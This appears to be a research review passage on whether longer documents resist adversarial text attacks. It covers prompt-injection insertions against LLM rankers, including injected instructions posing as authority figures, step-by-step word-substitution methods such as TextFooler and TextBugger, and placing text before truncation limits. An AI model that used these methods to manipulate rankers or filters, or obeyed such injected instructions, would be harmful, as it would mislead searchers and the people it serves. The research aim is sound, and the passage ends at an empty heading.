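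Even if dilution explains the order of the collections, their documents vary too little in length to show what would happen on the shop's page. A 40-word instruction would make up 45% of an average DBpedia document after insertion and 12% of an average Touché document, but only 1.3% of the shop's page. Apart from any unusually long documents in the collections, the experiment would not test percentages between 12% and 1.3%. Yin and colleagues could partly check their explanation with their existing data by comparing short and long documents within each collection, which would hold the type of search and the grading constant.

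### Five sentences instead of one

Longer texts were also harder to attack in a classifier experiment that substituted words instead of inserting text. *IDT* (Faustini, McIver and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for hiding personal information that a writer's style reveals. The method changes words so that one classifier can no longer identify, for example, the writer's native language, while another still recognises the topic. An attack succeeds only if it meets both conditions.

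IDT uses separate models, trained to predict the private attribute and the topic as the two classifiers do, to find words that reveal the attribute but matter little for the topic. It replaces some of them with words of similar meaning and the same part of speech. The most relevant experiment used English essays by learners with 11 different native languages. Its main test split the essays into single sentences, and IDT succeeded on 44.9% of the sentences that both classifiers had originally labelled correctly.

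Many of the essays were too long for the classifiers, so Faustini and colleagues also ran a test on chunks of five sentences. IDT and the three standard attacks they compared it with (TextFooler, TextBugger and BAE) all had more difficulty with the chunks.

The share of words that the attacks changed gives some support to dilution. IDT changed 7.6% of the words in single sentences and 2.6% in chunks, though it changed more words in total per chunk because a chunk is about five times as long. TextFooler's share fell from 8.0% to 3.5%. TextBugger's fell only from 10.3% to 9.9%, yet TextBugger also did worse on chunks, so a smaller changed share can't be the whole explanation.

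Faustini and colleagues also trained new classifiers for the chunks, and accuracy at identifying the writer's native language rose from 37.7% to 55.7%. Five sentences contain more clues than one, so the classifier may have been more certain of its answer before the attack. In the classifier formula above, this would mean a larger $r$, and the attacker would need a larger share of the text to flip the label. Length would then protect the text both by diluting the attack and by strengthening the evidence in the host.

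This result may apply even more strongly to insertions, because an insertion has to outweigh all the clues that support the correct label, while word substitution can remove some of them. However, the study didn't test insertions, and a chunk of five sentences is only as long as a paragraph.

### The same insertion in hosts of different lengths

A better test of dilution would insert the same text into similar documents of different lengths. Tamber and Lin came close in 2025. For each search, they asked GPT-4o to write highly relevant passages of about 50, 100 and 200 words, then inserted a random sentence at the start. A 15-word sentence would make up 23% of the shortest passage after insertion and 7% of the longest.

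Longer host documents generally helped the attacker. As the host grew from 50 to 200 words, the rate of strict success (first place, or the top grade from a relevance judge) rose for nine of the 11 models. It rose from 27.2% to 40.6% for the retriever Arctic-base, and from 93.0% to 100% for GPT-4o as a judge. Above 100 words, however, the rate fell for five models, including the retriever E5-sup, whose rate rose from 35.3% to 38.8% and then fell to 27.6%.

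These results are consistent with dilution, because Tamber and Lin's attacker wants the host to match the search and the inserted sentence to go unnoticed. A longer relevant host makes the irrelevant sentence a smaller part of the text, which Tamber and Lin give as one possible explanation. Dilution would therefore help someone hide an advertisement in a good article about sleep, but hinder someone trying to raise a weak page's ranking by adding a sentence about magnesium.

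The passages also differed in content, because GPT-4o wrote a new one for each length and the longer ones could include more useful information. The quality of the writing seems to have mattered too. For 10 of the 11 models, strict success was more common with generated passages of about 50 words than with top-scoring MS MARCO passages, even though MS MARCO passages are slightly longer on average.

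Another approach is to keep the total length roughly the same and vary the attacker's share of it. *SCI-Defense* (2026) tested this on a language model that ranks Amazon products. The attacks raised the product's rank in 27.5% of cases when the length limit was split evenly between the original product description and the inserted text, and in 25.4% when the inserted text got 90%. If dilution were the only effect, the larger share should have worked better. But the larger insertion also removed most of the original description, and that description may have helped the product match the search, so the two effects could have cancelled out.

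Recent results make very strong dilution of injected instructions unlikely. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) inserted instructions into papers, CVs, code changes and email threads of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. In one attack, the inserted text claimed to come from someone in authority, such as a conference organiser. Averaged over the four tasks, this attack achieved its goal in 61% of cases on GPT-5.6 and 98% on Qwen3.5-9B. Without an attack, the models produced the same outcomes in only 8% and 10% of cases. These tasks involve judging or summarising one document, so the figures may not carry over to rankers.

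Liu and colleagues also ran a controlled test and found that adding harmless text to the input affected the results. They suggest two possible causes, which their experiment can't separate. One is dilution, but of a different signal, since an attack may be harder for a defence to detect in a much larger input. The other is a change in the position of the injected instruction relative to the trusted one.

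*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), a study of a detector, has the cleanest design for isolating length. It used 500 clean and 500 attacked documents at each of seven lengths, from 20 to 2,000 words. All of them came from the same archive of Hillary Clinton's emails, so that differences in vocabulary would not distort the comparison, and the injected text always went in the middle. The test measured whether the detector flagged the attack, not whether the attack worked. Running the same documents through a ranker or classifier, with the same insertion at every length, would directly measure how much length dilutes the attack.

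## The case that long documents make attacks easier

An attacker who tests many changes and keeps the ones that work may do better on a long document, even if each change has less effect there. This argument comes mainly from work on word substitution attacks against classifiers. Almost every word can be replaced, so the shop's 3,000-word page has about fifteen times as many possible edits as a 200-word review, and the attacker needs only one version that works.

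### The arithmetic of many edits

Suppose the search engine's classifier labels the shop's page "advertising" and the owner wants "information". If each of $n$ candidate edits has probability $p$ of flipping the label, and the edits are independent, the chance that at least one works is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.005$, the chance is 22% for 50 candidates and 92% for 500.

Independence is a strong assumption, because all the edits are tested on the same classifier and the same text. Suppose the classifier's confidence is so high on half of all documents that no single edit can flip the label, while each edit has a 1% chance on the other half. The average is still 0.5%, but the success rate is now 20% with 50 candidates and 50% with 500, and adding more can't raise it further.

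The formula also assumes that an edit is as likely to succeed in a long document as in a short one. If dilution cuts each edit's chance of success from 0.005 to 0.0005 when the text becomes ten times as long, 500 candidate edits give a success rate of 22%, the same as 50 in the short text. Length helps the attacker only if the number of candidates grows faster than each one's chance of success shrinks.

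The formula underestimates the attacker's chances because it ignores combinations: edits that fail separately may succeed together. Fifty candidate edits make 1,225 pairs, and 500 make 124,750. No attacker can test every combination on a long page, so practical attacks need a way to choose which ones to try.

### How TextFooler searches

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed TextFooler for an attacker who sees the target's label and confidence score but nothing inside the model. The attack works as follows:

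1. The attacker deletes each word in turn and records how much the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. This gives a ranking of the words by importance, from which the attacker removes function words such as "the" and "when".
2. For the most important word, the attacker finds up to 50 near-synonyms and keeps those that are the same part of speech.
3. The attacker tries each synonym in the text and discards it if a separate language model finds that the meaning has changed too much.
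4. If any remaining synonym flips the label, the attacker chooses the one that best preserves the meaning and stops. Otherwise, the attacker keeps the synonym that lowers the classifier's confidence most and returns to step 2 with the next word.

Much of the attack's success comes from ranking words by their influence on the label. When Jin and colleagues instead chose words at random and changed the same share of the text, BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 4.0–12.5% to 59.2–80.8% on three collections of short texts. Extra words therefore help the attacker mainly if some of them strongly influence the label and the attacker can find them.

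Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each of several collections. These are the results for BERT classifiers:

| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence film reviews | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| News summaries | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
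| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Real and fake news articles | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

On IMDB, the attack also reduced the accuracy of two older kinds of neural network from about 90% to 0% and 0.3%, by changing only 3.5% and 5.1% of the words, respectively.

The two sets of film reviews make the best comparison because the task is the same. TextFooler flipped BERT's correct labels at similar rates, about 87% on the short reviews and 85% on the long ones. But it changed 16.7% of the words in the short reviews and only 6.1% in the long ones, or roughly 3 words per short review and 13 per long one. Long reviews are therefore easier to attack when measured by the share of words changed, but harder when measured by the number. The simple classifier model in the previous section predicts the same share at both lengths, so the lower share for long reviews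 suggests that the attacker benefits from having more words to choose from, although long reviews may also contain more mixed opinions.

The attack worked least well on the news articles, which were the longest texts. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the attack. They found it easy to make a real article look fake to the classifier but much harder to make a fake one look real.

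The number of model calls an attack needs grows almost in proportion to the document's length. Jin and colleagues report two to eight calls per word, with fewer per word on longer texts, and Saxena reports six to ten for the label-only attack. At five calls per word, the shop's page would need about 15,000 calls, including 3,000 to rank the words before changing any. Only an attacker with cheap access to the classifier, or a good surrogate model, could make that many.

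### Budgets that grow with the document

Researchers often limit a word-substitution attack to a percentage of the text. A 5% limit allows 10 changed words in a 200-word review but 200 in a 4,000-word document. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) used a looser limit of 20% and compared the results with earlier ones that allowed 50%. In a 4,000-word document, those limits would allow 800 and 2,000 changed words.

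A percentage budget can hide dilution because it lets the attacker change the same share of the text at every length. With a fixed budget of 10 words, the attacker could change 5% of a 200-word review but only 0.25% of a 4,000-word document. Two studies of the same attack could therefore reach different conclusions about the effect of length just because one limited the percentage of words changed and the other limited the number.

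The choice of budget matters even more when applying these results to insertions. Five per cent of the shop's page is 150 words, ten times the length of the sentence the owner wants to add. A success rate measured with a 5% budget is therefore weak evidence of what that one sentence could do.

### IMDB reviews over 300 tokens

The most direct evidence that length helps the attacker comes from *DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which compared IMDB reviews of different lengths. DiffuseDef is a defence for text classifiers that makes ten copies of the classifier's internal representation of a text, adds random noise to each, removes noise in several steps and averages the results. Li and colleagues compared it with other defences by running TextFooler on 1,000 randomly chosen reviews. The average IMDB review is 312 tokens long.

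They also plotted the share of reviews that withstood TextFooler against review length. The table gives the overall results and the trend for each classifier built on BERT.

| Classifier | Type of defence | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under TextFooler | Resistance as reviews get longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoBERT | Training that limits the information the model keeps about its input | 93.9% | 29.2% | Falls to nearly zero above 300 tokens |
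| FreeLB++ | Training on altered word vectors | 94.3% | 44.2% | Falls to nearly zero above 300 tokens |
| EarlyRobust | Adversarial training of a smaller, pruned network | 92.7% | 49.7% | Falls |
| RSMI | Random noise and masked words | 90.9% | 60.0% | Rises |
| DiffuseDef with FreeLB++ | Noise removal and averaging | 94.4% | 82.1% | Falls steadily but stays higher |
| DiffuseDef with RSMI | Noise removal and averaging | 90.2% | 80.9% | Falls steadily but stays higher |

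Under attack, a BERT classifier with no defence was only 7.7% accurate. With the FreeLB++ defence, accuracy was 44.2%, but nearly all of the reviews that withstood the attack must have been under 300 tokens. The average is therefore probably a poor guide to how well FreeLB++ protects longer documents. Its near-total failure came on reviews longer than roughly 230 words. *TextBugger* (2018) had found that length had little effect, but its test covered only texts of up to 200 words.

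Li and colleagues attribute the trend to longer texts having more possible adversarial versions. They conclude that, with enough model calls, an attacker is "guaranteed" to fool classifiers such as InfoBERT and FreeLB++. This claim goes further than their result, a defence rate close to zero under one attack.

The experiment also gave the attacker more resources on longer reviews. TextFooler could change up to 10% of the tokens and make up to 50 model calls per token, which allowed 10 changes and 5,000 calls on a 100-token review, and 40 changes and 20,000 calls on a 400-token review. The results therefore don't show how much the attacker gained from having more words to choose from and how much from being allowed to change more of them. Repeating the attack with the same limit at every length, such as 10 changes, would separate the two effects.

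Input limits may have exaggerated the trend. Li and colleagues trained DiffuseDef on IMDB with a sequence length of 256 tokens. If the classifiers also stopped at 256 tokens during the attacks, TextFooler would still have been allowed 60 changes to a 600-token review, and it could have made them all in the part the classifier processed. It could then have changed 23% of that part instead of 10%. Truncation wouldn't explain a decline among reviews shorter than 256 tokens.

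RSMI is the exception, with weak resistance on short reviews and stronger resistance on long ones. Li and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but they note elsewhere that randomness inside a classifier makes it harder to find the words that most affect its output. Deleting one word from a long review usually changes the confidence score only slightly, so random variation could hide the change and make TextFooler rank the words incorrectly. This can't be the whole explanation, because DiffuseDef also uses random noise, and even its RSMI-based version became less resistant as reviews got longer.

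### When the search can't keep up

More candidates help only if the attacker can search them. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) used particle swarm optimisation, which keeps a group of altered texts and repeatedly moves them towards the most promising changes. The attack flipped BERT's predictions on 98.7% of IMDB reviews, and the paper calls two collections of much shorter texts "harder".

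In *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) tested the same attack on misinformation classifiers and got the opposite result. The attack changed BERT's label for 68% of single sentences but only 34% of news articles. It made about four model calls per word on the sentences and only half a call per word on the articles, so it probably tried too few of the possible edits to the articles. Przybyła and colleagues also found that attacks that search very extensively became impractical on long texts.

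Their study did not cap model calls and covered four kinds of text. BERT-ATTACK, which is similar to TextFooler but uses BERT to propose replacement words, did best on the longest kind. The average lengths in the table come from Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024). Their paper, *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, also found that BERT-ATTACK did not change a BERT classifier's label for any news article when limited to 50 calls.

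| Text | Average length in words | BERT-ATTACK, average of four classifiers | TextFooler on BERT | TextFooler on Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 24 | 72% | 77% | 62% |
| Claims with evidence | 41 | 83% | 70% | 63% |
| Twitter threads | 320 | 62% | 41% | 36% |
| News articles | 709 | 90% | 92% | 51% |

The Twitter threads were the hardest to attack, although they are much longer than the sentences. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that each post in a thread gives the classifier some evidence about credibility, so the attacker has to change many posts. TextFooler also did worse on news articles than on sentences when it attacked Gemma 7B, a Google language model they trained as a classifier.

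The direction of the attack also mattered a great deal. The figures in the table count a change of label in either direction. In a separate test, Przybyła and colleagues attacked only texts that the classifier had correctly labelled as non-credible. BERT-ATTACK's success rate against Gemma 7B rose from 52% to 100% on Twitter threads and fell from 75% to 55% on news articles. News articles were easier to attack than single sentences in the first test (75% against 67%) but harder in the second (55% against 78%). Because the direction of the attack changes the results this much, comparing one kind of text with another can't establish that length makes attacks easier.

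Length may also help the attacker by making mistakes less damaging. Przybyła and colleagues examined the 20 highest-scoring BERT-ATTACK examples for each kind of text on their weakest classifier. In 13 of the 20 news articles, the edits went beyond exact synonyms but affected only a few unimportant sentences, so the article kept its overall meaning. Only one article changed meaning substantially, compared with eight of the 20 Twitter threads, where later posts rarely repeat what the first one said. The shop's page is probably more like a news article, since a clumsy synonym in one paragraph would leave most of its advice about sleep intact.

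### Language models as classifiers

Most of these results come from models that were already old by 2025, and the larger language models now used as classifiers seem much harder to fool with simple edits. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on mostly short texts, such as spam messages and toxic comments. PromptAttack, which has a language model add typos, swap synonyms or paraphrase without guidance on what to change, succeeded at most about 1% of the time. *JevAdvBench* (September 2026) reported that synonym swaps and search-based edits "barely move" Jev, a model built to make decisions with calibrated confidence.

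An attack on a long document could succeed even if each edit is unlikely to work. If each edit had one chance in 10,000 and each word offered five edits, the formula above would give a success rate of 10% for a 200-word text and 78% for the shop's page. This again assumes that edits are independent and don't become less effective as the document gets longer, which neither study tested.

Sultana and colleagues' own attack, DyDec, relies much less on the number of candidates. One language model explains why the classifier chose its label, a second turns the explanation into instructions, and a third rewrites the text. The process repeats for up to eight rounds if the label doesn't change or the meaning changes too much. DyDec succeeded in 47% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the task. Thousands of extra words help less when an attack needs only a few rounds, though a long text might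 take more rewriting.

Researchers still use TextFooler. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) used it to test defended classifiers on 500 IMDB reviews, and *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) applied it to scientific papers to mislead language models acting as peer reviewers. However, a brief literature search found no study that runs a word-substitution search against current LLM classifiers and reports success by document length. The steep decline above 300 tokens in Li and colleagues' results is therefore evidence about BERT-sized classifiers and may not hold for the models that would read the shop's page today.

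## The case that length itself makes little difference

A third view is that length itself has little effect, and that most of the measured differences between short and long texts come from how researchers set up their experiments. The main evidence is *TextBugger*, a 2018 attack on commercial sentiment services, whose success rate hardly changed with the length of the review on Google Cloud NLP, IBM Watson and Microsoft Azure.

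### Starting with the sentences that matter

TextBugger misspells words or swaps them for similar ones. An attacker who sees only labels and confidence scores proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker sends each sentence to the classifier separately, drops any whose label differs from the whole document's, and sorts the rest by confidence.
2. Starting with the top sentence, the attacker ranks its words by deleting each in turn, as in TextFooler.
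3. For the most important word, the attacker tries five small changes, such as removing a letter, and keeps the one that lowers confidence most.
4. The attacker repeats this with the next word, then the next sentence, until the label flips or the text has drifted too far from its original meaning.

The method assumes that a few sentences express the opinion and the rest mostly state facts. If so, extra factual sentences make a review longer without adding evidence for its label, and the attacker still has to change the same few sentences. This is the best reason to expect length not to matter, but it applies less well when every paragraph of a text supports the label.

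The search also needs relatively few calls on a long document. On the shop's page, the attacker would need 200 calls to sort the sentences, then up to 90 for each 15-word sentence attacked (15 deletions and 75 trial changes). If three sentences decided the label, the total would be about 470 calls, whereas TextFooler would need 3,000 just to rank the words.

### Flat success, but more edits

The *TextBugger* length test included no text over 200 words. *CERT-ED* (2024), a study of a defended classifier, split the IMDB film reviews into four groups by length, and the longest group averaged 461 words. The flat trend therefore doesn't cover the longer film reviews, let alone the shop's page.

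On two of the three services, Google and IBM, the attack shifted the classifier's confidence less on longer texts. *TextBugger* concludes that attacks on long documents are "a bit weaker". The success rate doesn't measure this difference, because a review that goes from 90% negative to 45% counts the same as one that goes from 90% to 10%. However, the smaller shift could also come from the attack stopping once the label flips. A single edit to a short text has a large effect and may push the confidence far past the point where the label flips. Each edit to a long text has a smaller effect, so the attack may stop just past that point.

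*TextBugger* also reports results for ten sentiment systems on two collections of film reviews, which average 32 and 215 words per review. The mean success rate was 90.2% on the short reviews and 89.2% on the long ones. The rate was higher on the long reviews for six systems and lower for four. But the attack changed about 4% of the words in both collections, which is one or two words in a short review and about ten in a long one. Because the attacker made more edits in the long reviews, each edit could have lost most of its effect without lowering the success rate.

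An older attack, DeepWordBug, was tested on the same texts and the same ten classifiers, and always changed 10% of the words. Its mean success rate was 62.5% on the short reviews and 51.1% on the long ones. Length had a clear effect on its success rate but almost none on the newer attack's.

In 2020, Saxena made the broader claim that the label-only attack succeeds more than half the time "no matter how long the text sequence". The evidence was again one collection of short film reviews and one of long ones, and the success rates on the two could both be above 50% and still differ widely.

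### How the two effects can cancel

Success can also stay flat because dilution and the larger number of possible edits offset each other, as in the earlier example where 500 edits did no better than 50. More generally, if each of $n$ independent edits has a chance of $c/n$ of flipping the label, the chance that at least one works is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{c}{n}\right)^n \approx 1-e^{-c}$$

The approximation has no $n$ in it, so the success rate is nearly the same at every length.

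The balance is exact only if each edit's chance of success is inversely proportional to the document's length. The table starts from the earlier example of 50 edits with a 0.5% chance each ($c = 0.25$) and varies how fast that chance falls as length grows.

| Each edit's chance of success | 50 edits | 500 edits | 3,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 22% | 92% | Nearly 100% |
| Falls with the square root of length | 22% | 55% | 86% |
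| Falls in proportion to length | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Falls faster (length to the power 1.5) | 22% | 8% | 3% |

There is no general reason for real classifiers to follow the third row. A trend that looks flat between 50 and 200 words could still rise or fall well before 3,000.

The cancellation also holds only if the attacker can test every edit. If the attacker stops after testing 50, the success rate in the third row drops from 22% to 2.5% for the document with 500 possible edits, and to 0.4% for the one with 3,000. A limit on model calls can therefore make long documents look safe when an attacker with more calls would succeed equally often on short and long ones.

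The shop owner, who wants to add one sentence, gains little from this kind of search. A sentence that fails in one paragraph will probably fail in the next, so testing it in 200 places is less useful than testing 200 independent edits. An owner who writes the sentence once and publishes it makes only one attempt, and so gains nothing from searching that could offset the dilution.

### What happened above 1,000 words

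A much larger collection of attacks seems to contradict the flat trend. Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) gathered the 1.5 million successful attacks in *TCAB* so that others could train systems to recognise them. They ran 12 attack methods, counting two toolkits' versions of one method separately, against three classifiers of BERT's generation on six datasets of tweets, comments and film reviews. They report that five methods, including TextFooler, TextBugger and DeepWordBug, failed on texts of more than 1,000 words.

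The graph behind this statement plots the cumulative number of successes, not the success rate. A method's line goes flat either when its attacks stop working or when there are no more long texts to attack. Average text length in the six collections ranges from 14 to 231 words, so texts over 1,000 words must be rare. The methods also attacked different numbers of texts. Dividing successes by success rates gives about 14,000 attempts on IMDB for one version of TextBugger and about 42,000 for the other, so the second version would have attacked roughly three times as many very long reviews.

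One of the five methods, a genetic algorithm called IGA, never succeeded on IMDB or on a set of Wikipedia comments. The Wikipedia comments average only 68 words, and IGA succeeded on 64% of another set of comments that average 51 words. A difference of 17 words can't plausibly explain that gap, so IGA's failures on very long texts probably have a cause other than length.

The limit on model calls is a likely cause for the other four methods. Asthana and colleagues allowed each attack 500 calls per text. TextFooler, TextBugger, DeepWordBug and BAE (which uses BERT to propose new words) are the only methods they describe as ranking words by importance before choosing which to change. In the code of TextAttack, one of the two toolkits they used, the search finishes this ranking before it makes any edits. Ranking takes one call per word, so if the toolkit counts these calls, a text of more than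 500 words would reach the limit before the first edit. This explanation fits DeepWordBug's success on most texts of under 500 words.

The success rates on short and long film reviews, which *TCAB* does report, also point to the limit:

| Attack | Film-review phrases (19 words) | IMDB reviews (231 words) |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 94% | 51% |
| BAE | 68% | 36% |
| DeepWordBug | 79% | 74% |
| TextBugger, using the classifier's output | 68% | 57% |
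| TextBugger, with full access to the classifier | 65% | 79% |

TextFooler's success rate fell by almost half in Asthana and colleagues' test, but in Jin and colleagues' own test it did about equally well on short and long reviews. Jin and colleagues' attack used an average of 1,134 calls to the classifier per IMDB review, more than twice the number Asthana and colleagues allowed.

The two versions of TextBugger show opposite effects of length. The version with full access can find the important words from the classifier's gradients, without calling the classifier once per word. It also makes a wider range of edits, so the call limit may not explain the whole difference. Still, the same attack on the same collections can look weaker or stronger on long texts depending on the toolkit.

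Truncation adds to the problem, since the classifiers read only the first 128 tokens of each IMDB review. Most of the calls used to rank the words in a 1,000-word review would have tested words past that point, which couldn't affect the label.

Asthana and colleagues mention no time limit, but other studies use one. *CERT-ED* counts an attack as failed if it takes more than 600 seconds, and notes that this favours a slower rival defence. The limit also favours long documents, because attacking them takes more calls and each call takes longer.

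A faster search doesn't fully solve this. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) describes BinarySelect, which removes each half of the text in turn, keeps the half with more influence, and repeats. It could find a single word on the shop's page in about 24 calls instead of 3,000. But it was less effective than testing every word, perhaps because the most important word can be in the half with less influence overall.

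### What else changes with length

The differences between collections can be much larger than any effect of length, and *CERT-ED* provides an unusually clear example. Its classifier makes many copies of a text, deletes most of the tokens in each at random, and takes a vote on the label. If $p$ is the share deleted, $\mu_1$ the winning label's share of the votes and $\mu_2$ the runner-up's, then no attacker can change the label with $r$ or fewer token edits, where

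$$r = \left\lfloor \log_{p} \frac{2+\mu_2-\mu_1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

In practice, *CERT-ED* uses statistical bounds on the two shares, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence. The document's length doesn't appear in the formula. An inserted token can affect a copy only if it survives the deletion, and its chance of surviving doesn't depend on the document's length. When the classifier deletes 95% of tokens, the guarantee covers at most 13 edits, even if the vote is unanimous, so it wouldn't cover the shop owner's 20-token sentence.

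The task affected the guarantee far more than length did. With 95% of tokens deleted, the median guarantee was 10 edits for emails in a spam-filtering test but three for IMDB reviews, although both collections average about 230 words. It was also three for news summaries averaging 38 words. These are worst-case guarantees for one kind of classifier, not measured attacks. Length does help indirectly, because long texts remain readable after heavier deletion. With 99% of tokens deleted, accuracy was 25% on the news summaries but 86% on news articles averaging 385 words.

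Classifiers can also be less accurate on longer documents before any attack. In *CERT-ED*, an undefended classifier correctly labelled 94.7% of the shortest group of IMDB reviews but 89.5% of the longest. Accuracy under attack would therefore fall by about five points between these groups even if the attack worked equally well at every length.

*To Transfer or Not to Transfer* (2020) describes a more extreme case, a fake-news classifier built on BERT. In its training data, 72% of the real articles filled the 512-token limit, but only 45% of the fake ones did, and the classifier learned to treat length as a sign of truth. Shortening real articles cut its accuracy on them from around 90% to 12%, with no adversarial words added. An experimenter who shortened articles to study length could easily mistake this drop for the effect of an attack.

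Some attacks counted as successes also change the meaning of the text. Asthana and colleagues asked people to judge a sample of the altered texts, and the original sentiment survived in only 50.7% of the film-review phrases and 52.4% of the IMDB reviews. The extra length did little to preserve the meaning, even though a long review has more unchanged text around each edit.

### High success, smaller loss

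For rankers, the choice of measure can reverse the apparent effect of length. The attacks that Yin and colleagues tested succeeded more often on DBpedia than on the TREC-DL 2019 web searches, but they reduced nDCG@10 more on TREC-DL. Average document length differs by only six words between the two collections, so it can hardly explain either result. Yin and colleagues suggest that better rankers lose more under attack, and a ranking that starts with a low score does have less room to fall.

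The two measures also come from different tests. The success rate is based on altering a single document, while the nDCG@10 figures are based on altering all the irrelevant documents among 100 candidates, so the altered documents competed with one another as well as with the relevant ones. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker could rarely alter so many.

Their results for Qwen3-32B on TREC-DL 2019 show that a small difference in attack success rate can accompany a large difference in damage to the ranking. The instruction that replaces the ranking task succeeded in 90.0% of four-document tests when it came at the end of the document and 85.8% when it came at the start. In the full ranking, it lowered nDCG@10 from 0.72 to 0.16 when placed at the end, but only to 0.40 when placed at the start.

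On TREC-DL 2019, attacks with high success rates usually did serious harm to ranking quality, and mean nDCG@10 across models and attacks fell from 0.66 to 0.29. But measuring only attack success or only ranking quality isn't enough to determine whether longer documents are safer.

### A controlled experiment

A good test would change only the length of a document. The experimenter could start with 400 web pages of at least 3,200 words, all from similar sites, and cut each to 1,600, 800, 400 and 200 words, keeping the same 200-word core in every version. The table lists the design choices that can distort the result and a way to handle each.

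| Design choice | How it can mislead | Setting in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edits | A percentage limit allows more edits in long texts and can hide dilution | Run one test with a fixed number and one with a fixed percentage |
| Model calls and time | A fixed limit can stop the search early on long texts | Compare a fixed limit with one that grows with length; report unfinished attacks separately |
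| Exclusion of long texts | A trend may look flat because the range is narrow | Keep every length, and use a model that can read the longest version |
| Different collections | Subject, style and grading change along with length | Compare versions of the same page |
| Measure of success | A yes-or-no result hides small shifts, and a high success rate may do little harm | Record the change in score, the success rate and, for rankers, the change in rank and nDCG@10 |

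The text added to the core needs two versions, one that is neutral, such as the history of a sleep clinic, and one that gives more evidence for the correct label. If only the second protects the page, the protection comes from the evidence rather than the length. For a ranker, the added text would be either unrelated or relevant to the search, and the competing documents would stay the same.

Each version also needs two controls, the page with no insertion and the page with a harmless sentence of the same length in the same place. The first would show whether the classifier relies on length. The second separates the effect of the adversarial wording from the effect of adding any sentence.

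The experimenter would then run two main tests. The first inserts the same prewritten sentence at every length and measures the change in score, with no search. The second lets the attacker search, with a fixed number of edits but enough calls to test the whole document. Together they can distinguish four possibilities:

| Possible effect of length | Change in score from the fixed sentence | Success rate of the search |
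|---|---|---|
| Dilution only | Falls | Falls |
| More useful edits only | Flat | Rises |
| The two cancel | Falls | Flat |
| No effect | Flat | Flat |

*TextBugger* reported only the success of a search, and a success rate that doesn't change with document length fits both of the last two rows. The difference matters to the shop owner, whose single sentence would work on a long page in the last row but might fail in the row above it.

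About 385 pages at each length would be enough to detect a fall in success from 50% to 40% with the usual 80% probability, and fewer might be enough because the test compares versions of the same page. The fixed-sentence test would take 10,800 model calls for 400 pages, counting both kinds of added text and both controls. The search, at five calls per word, would take 6.4 million calls for 400 pages of 3,200 words, so most experimenters would have to use fewer pages or a model they can run themselves.

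## How the system reads a long document

Some systems would read only the opening of the shop's 3,900-token page, some would score it in pieces, and some would process the whole text at once. The owner's sentence about magnesium could therefore determine the result under one design and have no effect under another.

### When the model stops reading

A system built on BERT often keeps the first 512 tokens and discards the rest, which is called truncation. On the shop's page, it would read about 13% of the text. A sentence past that point can't change the score, however well the owner writes it. A sentence before that point competes only with the tokens that the model reads. For $k$ tokens inserted at the start of a host with $m$ tokens, and a limit of $M$, the inserted share of the text the model reads is

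$$f_{\text{read}} = \frac{k}{\min(m+k,\; M)}$$

This share stops falling once the document passes the limit. The table shows what happens to a 20-token sentence when the limit is 512.

| Document length in tokens | Share of the whole document | Share of the text read, sentence at the start | Chance that the model reads a randomly placed sentence in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 20% | 100% |
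| 500 | 4% | 4% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 3.9% | 25% |
| 3,920 | 0.5% | 3.9% | 13% |

Two experiments on the same model could therefore give different results for how document length affects attack success. Success should level off above 512 tokens if the attacker always inserts text at the start, but keep falling if the attacker inserts it at random places, because the model then reads fewer and fewer of the insertions.

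Inserting text at the start also pushes an equal amount of genuine text past the limit. This hardly matters for 20 tokens. But if the owner put 512 tokens at the top of the page, the model would read only those, even though they would make up just 12% of the page. An attacker could flip a classifier's label this way without outweighing the evidence for the correct label, because the model would not read that evidence.

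*A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) tests truncation on a spam filter. The filter has two compression models, one built from spam and one from legitimate email, and labels a message according to which compresses it better. By default it reads only the first 2,500 bytes. Jorgensen and colleagues appended 500 words typical of legitimate email to half of the spam messages, then raised the limit. The filter's recall (the share of all spam it caught) fell from 0.702 with a limit of 5,000 bytes to 0.627 with 10,000. The filter missed more spam at the higher limit because it read more of the added words.

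A recall of 0.5 would mean that the filter caught all the untouched spam and none of the altered spam. Recall was close to that on messages stripped of HTML and common words, at 0.503 with a 5,000-byte limit and 0.482 with a 10,000-byte limit. Stripping makes messages shorter, so the added words probably fell within the byte limit more often. Truncation helped this filter only because the added words came last, and a spammer could put them first.

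Truncation may also explain a pattern in Wu and colleagues' results on rankers. When one of their comparison attacks replaced the first 50 words of a document with random words, 65.9% of the documents rose in rank, compared with only 10.7% when it replaced the last 50. The pattern reversed on passages, which are short enough for the ranker to read in full: 9.3% rose when the attack replaced the first 20 words and 20.7% when it replaced the last 20. If the last words of a long document were past the ranker's input limit, changing them couldn't have affected its rank. But the ranker may also have read those words and given them little weight.

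### Adding up the evidence

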